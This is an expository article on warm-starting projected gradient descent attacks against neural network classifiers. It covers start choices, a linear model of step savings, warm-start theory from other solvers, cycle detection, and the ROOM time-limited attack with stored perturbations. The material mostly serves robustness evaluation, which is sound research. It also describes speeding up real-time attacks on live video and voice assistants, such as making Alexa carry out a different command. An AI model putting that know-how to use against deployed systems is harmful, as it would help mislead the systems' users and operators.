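# Warm-starting projected gradient descent attacks from precomputed perturbations

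## How a PGD attack works and where it starts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. The attack starts with an initial change and improves it in many small steps, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. In most published work, the initial change is either zero or random noise. A warm start instead uses a change computed earlier, often before anyone had seen the input under attack, in the hope that fewer steps will be enough.

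Researchers use PGD mainly to evaluate defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for doing so. Developers also use it in adversarial training, where they train a model on adversarial examples computed against that model as it learns. People who want to keep AI systems from reading their photographs can add the same kind of perturbation to the images.

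### Classifiers, losses and attackers

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, x, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a score for every possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 150,000 of these numbers, or coordinates, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make a loss small. The loss L(x, y) is a number that measures how badly the network's scores for x fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead changes the input to make the loss large. If x + δ still looks like x to a person but the network gives it a wrong label, then x + δ is an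 adversarial example and δ is the perturbation.

The threat model sets the rules for the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and may instead run PGD on a surrogate model, hoping that the resulting perturbations also fool the target model.

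The capability that matters most for PGD is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest absolute value any coordinate of δ may have. This condition is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the maximum norm, the largest absolute coordinate of δ. Typical budgets are small. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) used 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Carlini and colleagues concede that such a threat model matches real-world threats poorly, but they value it because it is well defined.

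### The update

Among all the permitted perturbations, the attacker wants the one with the highest loss. No formula gives it directly, so PGD climbs towards it:

δ(t+1) = Π[δ(t) + α·sign(∇L(x + δ(t), y))]

δ(t) is the perturbation after t steps. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and each of its entries gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one coordinate increased slightly. The backward pass computes all the entries at once. The sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or (rarely) 0. The step size α then sets how far each coordinate moves, so all coordinates with nonzero gradients move the same distance, regardless of the gradient's size. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted point. For the maximum norm, this means clipping, which sets values above ε to ε and values below −ε to −ε.

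The result must also remain a valid image. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write this in *AttackBench* as a box constraint that requires every coordinate of x + δ to lie between 0 and 1. In practice, the attack enforces this by clipping a second time.

The name "projected gradient descent" is a little confusing, since the attack increases the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD standard, explains it as descent on the negative of the loss.

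This example uses a three-pixel input, with ε = 0.03, α = 0.02 and a perturbation that starts at zero. The gradients are invented, and the remaining values are calculated.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input x | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Gradient at x | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| δ after the first step, before clipping | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| δ(1), after clipping | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
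| Gradient at x + δ(1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| δ after the second step, before clipping | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| δ(2), after clipping | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Attacked input x + δ(2) | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

In the first step, adding 0.02 to pixel 2 would raise it from 0.99 to above the valid maximum of 1, so its perturbation is cut to 0.01. In the second step, the attack computes the gradient at the new point, where the sign for pixel 2 has changed, so the pixel's value decreases. Pixels 1 and 3 have reached the budget and will stay there as long as their gradients keep the same sign. An attack that started at (0.03, 0, −0.03) would have had both pixels at the budget before computing any gradients.

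The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, y′. To lower the loss for y′, it replaces y with y′ in the update and changes the plus sign in front of α to a minus. An untargeted attack is easier in theory, but Carlini and colleagues note that aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes works better in practice. When warm-starting a targeted attack, a stored perturbation that pushes images towards "dog" is unlikely to help if the target is "truck".

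### Zero, noise and restarts

The formula does not specify the starting perturbation, δ(0). Doldo and colleagues call starting from zero the simplest form of PGD. This version is deterministic, at least in theory, so repeating it with the same settings adds nothing. A random start draws each coordinate of δ(0) uniformly between −ε and ε, so repeating the attack can improve the result. Each repeat from fresh noise is called a restart, and the best result across runs is kept for each image. According to Carlini and colleagues, an older attack, the Basic Iterative Method, is nearly the same as PGD without the random first step.

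*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a fairly typical PGD protocol, with a uniform random start, a step size of ε/4, 20 steps and three restarts. At that step size, a coordinate takes four steps to get from zero to the edge of the budget.

Mądry and colleagues used random starts partly to study the loss itself. As a function of δ, the loss has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers it, and an attack that only climbs may get stuck on a poor one. Earlier researchers had concluded that the search was intractable. The group took five images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended about as far apart as two random points within the budget would be, yet their final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would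 find much better maxima than PGD does. Random starts also suited their training, because the attack began from a new point each time an image was reused. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) credits this with making the training examples more diverse.

If all starts led to about the same loss, restarts should barely matter, but the accuracy results are mixed. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, 100 steps from one start left accuracy under attack at 91.8%, and 20 starts lowered it to 89.3%. An appendix to *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger difference on CIFAR-10. A 100-step attack without restarts lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while an outside evaluator who ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, though on a subset of 1,000 images. Doldo and colleagues gained at most about a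 third of a percentage point by dividing a budget of 500 steps among several starts.

These results are compatible. A thousand restarts take a thousand times as much computation as one run, and even when final losses are close together, some images are so near the boundary between two labels that a slightly better run moves them across it. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starts has proved effective. They add that a random offset helps against gradient masking, where a defended model's gradients give an attacker no useful direction.

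Random noise does not give an attack a useful direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) states formally that a symmetric random start has, in expectation, zero alignment with the sign of the true gradient. Equivalently, the sign agreement p, the share of coordinates on which the start has the same sign as the gradient, averages one half. Some attacks use information from earlier runs in later ones. The method in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) draws its restarts at half the size of the best perturbation found so far, so it reuses that perturbation's size but not its direction.

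### Between offline and online

At the other extreme, an attacker can do all the computing in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one fixed perturbation can change a network's label on most natural images. A perturbation v is universal for a classifier f if its size stays within the budget and f(x + v) differs from f(x) with probability at least 1 − η for a randomly drawn image x, where η is the failure rate the attacker will tolerate.

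To build such a perturbation, the group went through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v did not change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then projected v back inside the budget. With 10,000 images and a maximum-norm budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Applying v to a new image takes one addition and no gradient. Ordinary PGD runs a separate optimisation for every image, which Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) call per-instance generation in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

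*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that starts from a stored pattern and runs under a time limit. It divides the attacker's time into an offline budget, for work done before the input is known, and an online budget, for work done afterwards. Conventional PGD has no offline budget and unlimited online time, while a universal perturbation has unlimited offline time and no online budget. Warm-started attacks fall between the two, using offline work to produce δ(0) and online steps to fit it to the image.

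The stored start may be a universal perturbation that took hours to compute, or the result of attacking the previous frame of a video, in which case the "offline" work was done only a fraction of a second earlier. A generator, a network trained to output perturbations, is trained offline but run online on the new image.

### What "faster" can mean

Researchers measure the speed of an attack in different ways. One measure is the number of steps needed to reach a given success rate. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take both images and text, and found that 50 steps from a generator's output gave 63.4% success, while 300 steps from noise gave 61.6%. For a single image, the equivalent measure is what Durgule calls steps-to-failure, the first step at which the model's predicted label is wrong.

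One can instead fix the number of steps and compare success rates. In the work of Shahgir and colleagues, the generated start raised the success rate of the same attack by 7.4 percentage points when both runs took 300 steps. If success rate is plotted against steps for each start, the number of steps saved is the horizontal gap between the curves and the gain in success rate is the vertical gap. These two measures can give very different impressions, because where the curves are nearly flat, a gain of a percentage point or two can correspond to hundreds of steps.

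Reducing the number of steps doesn't always reduce the running time by the same proportion, though. Cinà and colleagues object to comparing attacks by iterations, because one iteration may include restarts or internal tuning. They count forward and backward passes instead, and record the running time separately. Doldo and colleagues' method for stopping hopeless attacks early cut the steps on one CIFAR-10 model by 46% but the running time by only 35%. On a CIFAR-100 model, it cut the steps by 1.7% but increased the running time by 1.9%. Using a stored pattern adds almost no time to each attack, but using a generator adds the time needed to run it.

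Doldo and colleagues also point out that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries runs every step without checking whether the attack has already succeeded. With such code, even a perfect start saves no time unless the user lowers the number of steps. A head start may save little even when the code does check, because it can shorten only attacks that succeed. In the group's evaluation of one ImageNet model, successful attacks took 3.6 steps on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of 1,000 steps and accounted for nearly all of the 29 million steps.

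The strictest measure is total computation, including the offline work. If the preparation takes C, and each attack takes a from a cold start and b from the prepared one, the break-even number of inputs is C / (a − b). Shahgir and colleagues trained their generator on 50,400 image pairs before using it. That may well be worthwhile for someone protecting a large photograph collection, but hardly for someone with a dozen pictures.

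How much an attack's speed matters depends on who is attacking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that artificial limits on an attacker's computing power are meaningless, because a model is no more robust if finding adversarial examples takes ten seconds instead of one. For an evaluator, then, speed is a convenience. Guesmi and colleagues consider an attacker with a real time limit, who must finish before the next piece of video or speech arrives.

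A different start can also change where the attack ends up, for better or worse, which is not the same as speeding it up. *PrivMark* (2026), a method that perturbs images so that vision-language models leak less private information, may be an example. Its warm start led PGD to a local optimum that random starts did not find within the same number of steps, and replacing it with zero at equal compute worsened two of the method's measures by 4 to 8 percentage points. But an attack without the warm start might have reached an equally good result with more steps. To check, one can give both attacks more steps until doubling the number no longer raises the success rate, as Carlini and colleagues advise for any attack. If a gap remains at that point, the start has changed the result.

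## What a head start can save: size, direction and number of steps

A precomputed perturbation gives an attack a head start in size, because its coordinates are already some way from zero, and in direction, if more than half of them have the sign that raises the loss. To see how much each helps, suppose that the loss is linear in the perturbation and that every coordinate has an equally large effect. The gradient is then the same everywhere, and the best perturbation has each coordinate at +ε or −ε, with the gradient's sign. The calculation below is arithmetic on the PGD update and comes from no published paper. Real networks break its assumptions, often badly, but it is a useful baseline for interpreting the measurements.

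### A linear model

Let the gain be the average distance the coordinates have moved in the direction that raises the loss, with moves the other way counting as negative. From a start at zero, each step moves every coordinate by α in that direction, so the gain after t steps is tα until it reaches its maximum of ε after ε/α steps.

A full-size start has every coordinate at +ε or −ε. If its sign agreement is p, then a share p of the coordinates is already in the right place, and clipping keeps it there. The remaining share, 1 − p, begins at the wrong edge of the budget and moves by α per step. The gain after t steps is therefore

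pε + (1 − p)(−ε + tα),

again up to a maximum of ε. Before the first step this equals (2p − 1)ε, so the warm start begins ahead whenever p is above one half. But only the wrong coordinates are still moving, so its gain grows by (1 − p)α per step, while the cold start's grows by α. They draw level at

t* = (2p − 1)ε / (pα).

After that, the cold start is ahead until step 2ε/α, when the warm start catches up. A coordinate takes that many steps to cross from one edge to the other.

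The table gives the gain as a multiple of ε when ε/α = 4, the ratio that Durgule and many others use. Both warm starts have p = 0.7.

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From zero | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full-size warm start | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Half-size warm start | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
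| Uniform random noise | 0 | 0.234 | 0.438 | 0.609 | 0.75 | 0.938 | 1 |

Here t* is about 2.3. The full-size warm start is well ahead after one step, barely ahead after two and behind after three. By the fourth step the cold start has finished, but 30% of the warm start's coordinates are still at zero, because a coordinate that starts with the wrong sign takes eight steps to reach its final value, while one that starts at zero takes four.

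A worse start loses its lead sooner. With p = 0.9, the lead lasts three full steps. A full-size start needs p above about 0.57 to be ahead after one step.

The number of steps matters too. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with a budget of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale), a step size of 2 and seven steps, one too few to move a coordinate from −8 to +8. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. A coordinate that started at −0.3 and needed to reach +0.3 would get only to +0.1. But the small steps also prolong the advantage of a good start. With p = 0.7 on MNIST, a full-size start would lead for the first 17 steps.

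### Choosing the size

Halving the size of the start hedges against wrong directions. Coordinates that start in the right direction still have some distance to go, but those that start in the wrong direction need six steps to correct instead of eight. In the table, the half-size start is slightly behind the full-size one after one step, well ahead of both the full-size and cold starts after two, and narrowly ahead of the cold start after three. It falls behind the cold start only from the fourth step.

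The best size for the start depends on T, the number of steps the attacker can run. If the start is too small, the coordinates that begin in the right direction end short of the edge of the budget. If it is too large, they reach the edge early and gain nothing from the remaining steps, while the wrong ones have further to travel. When T is at most ε/α, the best size is ε − Tα, which brings the right coordinates to the edge on the last step. At ε/α = 4, that is three quarters of the budget for a one-step attack, half for two steps, and zero for four. This holds for any p above one half. A higher p increases the gain from the start but does not change the best size, at least while the loss is linear.

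An attacker could take bigger steps instead of using a warm start. With α = ε, the cold start reaches the best corner in a single step, so no stored perturbation can beat it. With α = 2ε, every start reaches that corner in one step, even one with all its signs wrong. In the linear model, a warm start therefore saves time only when the steps are small. People use small steps because real losses curve, and the best step size varies between models. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, searched a range from 0.2ε to 2ε for PGD and separately tuned the step sizes of the attacks they compared it with. A comparison between warm and cold starts should also tune the step size for each, since one that suits the first may work poorly for the second.

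Yang and colleagues also found that having more coordinates at the edge does not make a perturbation stronger. They compared PGD with a variant that drops the sign function and records how far each coordinate would have gone without clipping. After seven steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, PGD had 86.9% of coordinates at ±ε and reduced accuracy to 43.19%. The variant had 70.6% of coordinates at ±ε and reduced accuracy slightly further, to 42.88%.

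### How good the direction can be

For a full-size start, the average alignment between the start's signs and the gradient's is 2p − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Random noise has p = 0.5 on average. With 150,000 coordinates, the standard deviation is about 0.0013, so almost every draw falls between 0.495 and 0.505. In practice, restarting from fresh noise will never produce a start with p = 0.7.

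*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* proves that a start drawn from an image's own frequency statistics has positive expected alignment, provided that these statistics track the model's sensitivities closely enough. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, such a start had to reach an average maximum-norm size of 0.078 to change the label, compared with 0.315 for uniform noise. The attack uses only the model's predicted labels and computes no gradients, but the comparison shows that a better direction alone can reduce the required size about fourfold.

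The same formulas hold when some coordinates have larger gradients than others, if p is redefined as the share of total gradient size on which the start has the right sign. A stored pattern with the right sign on only about half of the coordinates could still be valuable if it were right where the gradient is large. The same paper cites earlier findings that having the right signs on the top 20% to 30% of gradients is enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

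The linear model has only one gradient, but in a real network the gradient changes as the attack moves, so it is harder to say which gradient p should refer to. Agreement with the gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide to agreement with the finished attack. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared single-step and multi-step perturbations of 1,000 ImageNet images. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3 classifier and 0.02 on a version trained against single-step attacks. If all coordinates were at ±ε, the signs would agree on a fraction of about 0.57 and 0.51 of coordinates, respectively. This conversion is rough because multi-step attacks leave some coordinates inside the budget, but by this measure the model's own first gradient would make a mediocre warm start. Mądry and colleagues also found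 adversarial perturbations that pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the clean image.

### Why noise can beat zero

Based on the last row of the table, an attack that starts from noise should trail one that starts from zero at every step until both reach the best corner, because noise has no useful direction and half of its coordinates have to cross zero before they help. The predicted gap after four steps is a quarter of the budget. Yet most evaluators start from noise, and many report that it helps.

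With enough steps, the prediction fits the experiments better than it first seems to. In the linear model, an attack started from noise is nearly as strong after seven steps as one started from zero. Yang and colleagues also found almost no difference after seven steps, with accuracy at 43.2% from random starts and 43.27% from zero.

Single-step attacks show the effect of a head start more clearly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε from the clean image. Tramèr and colleagues proposed adding a small random step before the gradient step, within the same total budget. In the linear model, the random step wastes the part of the budget it uses. Mądry and colleagues tried both versions on CIFAR-10. The random step strengthened the attack on two ordinarily trained networks, lowering accuracy from 27.5% to 19.6% and from 32.7% to 25.1%. It weakened the attack on two networks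 trained against PGD, where accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.9% and from 56.1% to 60.3%.

The linear model gets the PGD-trained networks right and the ordinary ones wrong, probably because of curvature. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of their adversarially trained Inception model around individual images and found sharp bends very close to the clean input. The gradient there was a poor guide to the loss a little further away, and a random step moved the attack out of this region before it computed a gradient. On this model, a random step followed by one gradient step even beat two gradient steps. The average gradient at the images was larger than on the ordinary model (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss there was not simply flat. Training against PGD exposes a network to attacks from all over the budget, which probably leaves fewer such bends, in which case the random step only weakens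 the attack.

Random noise does not reliably overcome misleading gradients, however. On networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against FGSM, the random step lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point (from 90.9% to 90.4% on one network), while seven steps of PGD lowered it to zero.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation for the use of random steps during training. Random noise followed by a clipped gradient step produces a smaller perturbation, on average, than a full-size step from zero, because some coordinates end up inside the budget. With the paper's budget of 8/255 and step of 10/255, the typical (root-mean-square) size of a coordinate is about 7.1/255. A linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over this shorter distance. This benefit comes from the smaller size rather than the randomness itself, so a half-size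 warm start would share it.

When the loss is flat at the clean image, any start other than zero can also have an advantage. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's score is that label's predicted probability minus one, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the probability is close to one. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the gradient's size doesn't matter unless entries round to zero. Those entries then have a sign of zero and do not change the perturbation.

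Some of the apparent advantage of noise comes from restarts, which don't help a zero start. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts per input raised attack success rates on all four of its datasets. A fair comparison would give the zero start as many steps as all the random starts combined.

### Several solutions

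The linear model has a single best perturbation, so "close to the solution" is easy to define. In real networks, Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima, at angles of about 90° to one another. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point.

A start that averages several good stored perturbations may have a lower loss than any of them, and the attack must then raise the loss by moving towards one of them. But the average still has a higher loss than random noise. A start also doesn't need to be near a particular maximum to be useful, because the maxima have similar losses and the attack can succeed by reaching any of them.

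Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in one step, for a network with a single hidden layer and squared-error loss. The bound grows with the loss before and after the step and with the distance the clipped perturbation moves. They conclude that a strong perturbation at one step leads to larger gains at the next, which would mean that the benefit of a good head start compounds. But an upper bound cannot guarantee any gain. For a full-size warm start, the already high loss raises the bound, but most coordinates are at the edge of the allowed range and cannot move further out, which lowers it.

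Their measurements of ordinary PGD are more informative. Starting from noise on the same adversarially trained model, the attack developed like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 65.51 | 52.8 | 46.74 | 44.89 | 43.84 | 43.43 | 43.19 |
| Coordinates at ±ε (%) | 31.7 | 52.5 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

In the linear model, the share of coordinates at the edge would rise by the same amount at each step until it reached 100%. Here it rises quickly for three steps and then slows abruptly, which suggests that the gradient keeps changing sign for many of the remaining coordinates. Those coordinates have no fixed "right" sign that a stored perturbation could supply.

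The accuracy row shows how quickly the value of a head start fades as the attacker takes more steps. If a head start were worth exactly one step of progress, an attacker who can take only one step would get the result of two, and accuracy would fall by a further 12.7 points. The same head start would give an attacker who takes six steps the result of seven, and accuracy would fall by only a further 0.24 points.

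### What theory says about warm-started solvers

Research on other iterative algorithms has a general result of this kind. Many solvers converge linearly, which means that each iteration multiplies the remaining error by at most some constant β below 1. From an initial distance D, the error after t iterations is at most β^t·D. Starting at a smaller distance D′ then saves about

ln(D/D′) / ln(1/β)

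iterations. The required accuracy does not appear in the formula, so a closer start saves a fixed number of iterations however long the solver runs. With β = 0.9, starting ten times closer saves 22 iterations, which is nearly everything in a run of 25 and very little in a run of 1,000.

Sambharya, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Warm-Start Fixed-Point Optimization Algorithms*, trained neural networks to predict starts for such solvers. In their simplest example, gradient descent on a quadratic function of 20 variables, the saving is almost perfectly constant:

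| Required residual | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations from a cold start | 286 | 515 | 744 |
| Iterations from a learned start | 50 | 279 | 509 |
| Iterations saved | 236 | 236 | 235 |
| Share saved | 83% | 46% | 32% |

The residual is the distance the current point moves in one iteration. The same warm start saves 83% or 32% of the work, depending on the stopping point.

In this example, the network that produced the successful start was trained on the error that remained after 60 solver iterations. Another network was trained to predict the solution directly, without accounting for the solver, and its starts needed 16 more iterations than a cold start at every accuracy in the table. Ten of the variables ranged far more widely than the others, so training mainly reduced the error in those ten, which gradient descent corrects quickly anyway. The running time depends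 on the slow variables, where training had done little to reduce the error.

The group also gives a two-dimensional example with three starts equally far from the solution. One converges much faster than the others because the projection moves it straight to where it needs to be. PGD also uses a projection, and it moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient at the same speed. The coordinates that take longest are therefore those at the wrong edge and those whose gradient keeps changing sign. A warm start that is only close on average to a finished perturbation may not help these coordinates.

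A start can also help at first but hurt later, as in the linear model. When Sambharya and colleagues controlled a simulated quadcopter, starts from a network trained for 15 iterations cut the number of iterations needed to reach a residual of 0.01 from 682 with a cold start to 79, but raised the number needed to reach 0.001 from 2,262 to 5,728. Starts from a network trained for 60 iterations needed 50 and 277, respectively.

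*Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for solvers that alternate between updating two groups of variables. The starting point affects the bound only through a term proportional to ρ^K, where ρ is below 1 and K is the number of rounds. Errors from early rounds fade in the same way, so accurate later rounds can make up for a poor start.

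For some other algorithms, a closer start saves a proportion of the run instead of a fixed number of iterations. *Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, a 2026 paper on learned starts, relies on a classical bound for functions with sharp corners, in which the number of iterations grows with the square of the starting distance. Halving that distance cuts the bound to a quarter at any required accuracy.

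In some algorithms, iterations also differ in how much computation they take. *Learning Warm Starts for the Simplex Method from Measured Solver Cost* (2026) studies the simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the permitted region. The learned starts skipped early steps, which take little computation, and left the later ones, which take more. Installing them also took about five times as much computation as the standard setup, and on some classes of problem they increased the total computation. In *Learned Preconditioning for a Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* (2026), learned starts cut iterations by 63% to 67% on four benchmark classes. On a separate set of problems with 1,000 variables, they cut iterations by only 48% but running time by 67%. PGD is simpler in this respect because all its steps take about the same amount of computation.

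These theorems don't cover PGD on a neural network, because they assume convex or similarly well-behaved problems and PGD with a fixed step size may not converge. The saving is also fixed in the linear model, where even a perfect start saves only ε/α steps compared with starting from zero. That is four steps in the usual setting, however long the attack runs.

### Cycles and early success

Doldo and colleagues found that many long attacks cycle through the same perturbations. With a fixed step size and a start at zero, each coordinate of the perturbation can take only a few values (nine, if α = ε/4 and the valid pixel range does not interfere). The update has no randomness and no memory of earlier steps, so if the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same sequence forever. If that sequence contains no adversarial example, the attack will never succeed.

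The simplest cycle has two points. Suppose the loss is highest just outside the budget, at a point that lies between two positions one coordinate can take. At the left position the gradient points right, so the attack steps right and overshoots. The gradient there points left, so the attack steps back. The group also found longer cycles, more often on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet. All the cycles they observed lay on the boundary of the budget. Cycles can take a long time to form. In two runs on one CIFAR-10 model, they began after 845 and 934 steps.

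The idea that PGD can oscillate dates back to at least 2019, when *WITCHcraft* gave each coordinate a random step size at each iteration, partly to keep the attack from bouncing between two points. Auto-PGD, a widely used variant, adapts its step size and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement.

Doldo and colleagues kept the step size fixed, but stored a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stopped the attack when one recurred. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, all twelve defended models they tested had exactly the same accuracy as under standard PGD. The method cut the total number of steps by 42% to 92% on five ImageNet models. It cut them by more than 95% on two of the four CIFAR-100 models, but by less than 2% on the other two, because most failed attacks on those two never repeated a perturbation within the limit.

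Cycling did not make the fixed-step attack weak. At 500 steps, it left accuracy up to 11 points lower than Auto-PGD did on five of seven CIFAR models. The group reports Auto-PGD results only with the cross-entropy loss, but says the alternative loss designed for Auto-PGD made little difference.

Most successful attacks need only a few steps. The median successful attack took three steps on eleven of the twelve models and two on the twelfth. The median was also three on an undefended ImageNet classifier. The standard PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART keeps running after an attack has succeeded.

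Even with a check for success, a warm start can save little. In the ImageNet evaluation, the successful attacks on about 9,700 images used only about 35,000 of the 29 million steps. A start that let these attacks succeed without any steps would therefore save about 0.1% of the total. Cycle detection cuts the total to 2.7 million steps, of which the same start would save 1.3%.

A stored perturbation might save more steps on slow successful attacks and on failed attacks. On one CIFAR-100 model, successful attacks took a median of two steps but a mean of eight, and Doldo and colleagues note that some images take thousands. A stored perturbation that happened to suit those images could save far more than four steps on each. Failed attacks might also reach their cycles sooner from a better start. On the same ImageNet model, they took a median of 82 steps before detection stopped them, so there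 are more steps to save than on successful attacks. Doldo and colleagues tested neither possibility, because they began their runs at zero and used random noise for restarts.

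## Offline patterns for attacks under a time limit

An attacker altering live video at 25 frames per second has 40 milliseconds for each frame. Guesmi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hears the start of a command to Amazon's Alexa, predicts the rest, and must quickly compute a perturbation that makes the device carry out a different command. Saving a few steps could decide whether such attacks succeed.

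*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) had already presented an attack on voice command recognition that ran while the person was speaking. Its generator took in the audio so far and output a perturbation for audio that had not yet arrived. The researchers trained the generator to imitate a slower attack that had no time limit, and it performed somewhat worse than that attack. ROOM, the attack by Guesmi and colleagues, needs only a stored perturbation for each pair of true and target classes, not a generator.

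### How ROOM works

ROOM is a white-box, targeted attack. In the offline phase, the attacker chooses a source class and a target class, say handwritten 3s that the network should read as 8s. They run an ordinary targeted attack on m different images of a 3 and save the m perturbations. They then compute the Pearson correlation between every two of these, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The score of perturbation P(i) is the sum of its correlations with the others:

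S(i) = Σ corr(P(i), P(k)), over all k ≠ i.

The attacker stores the perturbation with the highest score. The group proposes that each perturbation has a static part, which depends only on the two classes, and a part that depends on the individual image. The perturbation that most resembles the others should therefore contain more of the static part than any other.

In the online phase, a new image of a 3 arrives. The attack starts from the stored pattern and takes PGD steps towards the label 8, checking the elapsed time before each step. It stops when the time runs out or it reaches a set number of steps.

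ROOM always stores a perturbation from a single image, and combining several would probably give a better start. Suppose each coordinate has a preferred sign for the class pair, and each image's perturbation has that sign with probability 0.75, independently of the other images. Two perturbations then agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of coordinates, so the sign agreement p between a stored perturbation and the one for a new image is 0.625. A majority vote over 100 images would recover the preferred sign almost everywhere and raise p to about 0.75. The group compared patterns with different scores but did not try a vote or an average.

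The offline phase also grows quickly with the number of classes, because each ordered pair of classes needs m attacks. Ten classes make 90 pairs, and ImageNet's thousand classes make 999,000. An attacker who cares about only one target class needs just 9 or 999 of these pairs, respectively.

### What the perturbations have in common

To test the score, Guesmi and colleagues started attacks from the perturbations with the lowest, median and highest scores. Higher scores gave stronger attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack fell below 20% when the attack started from the highest-scoring perturbation, but stayed as high as 90% when it started from the lowest-scoring one. A larger m also helped, because a larger set is more likely to contain a high-scoring perturbation. The perturbations all came from the same kind of attack with the same budget, so they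 were probably similar in size, and most of the difference in attack strength must come from their direction.

The group also found that perturbations for the same pair of classes correlate more strongly than perturbations for different pairs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The common pattern is visible on MNIST, where the perturbations change the digit's strokes to look more like the target digit. The patterns on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret.

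Some of the correlation on MNIST may have little to do with the network, though. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white, so a valid perturbation can only brighten the background and darken the strokes. Two images of a 3 have similar backgrounds and strokes, so their perturbations will share many signs whatever the target. One could check this by correlating perturbations with the same source class but different targets.

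The comparison also counts two pairs as different if they share a target but not a source, so it cannot show whether a good pattern has to fit both classes. There is some evidence that the target matters more. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) optimised single perturbations over many images to move them from one class to another. When they used only images of the source class, the perturbation also moved many images of other classes to the target. To make the attack less conspicuous, they added a loss term penalising changes to the other classes. Even then, on two ImageNet networks, the perturbations moved 17% and 14% of the other images to the target, along with 73% of the images in the source class. These are averages over ten class pairs, with a budget of 15/255, about twice the one ROOM used on ImageNet.

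If this carries over to ROOM, one pattern per target class might work nearly as well as one per pair of true and target classes. The attacker would then need 1,000 patterns for ImageNet instead of 999,000, and would not need to know the image's true class.

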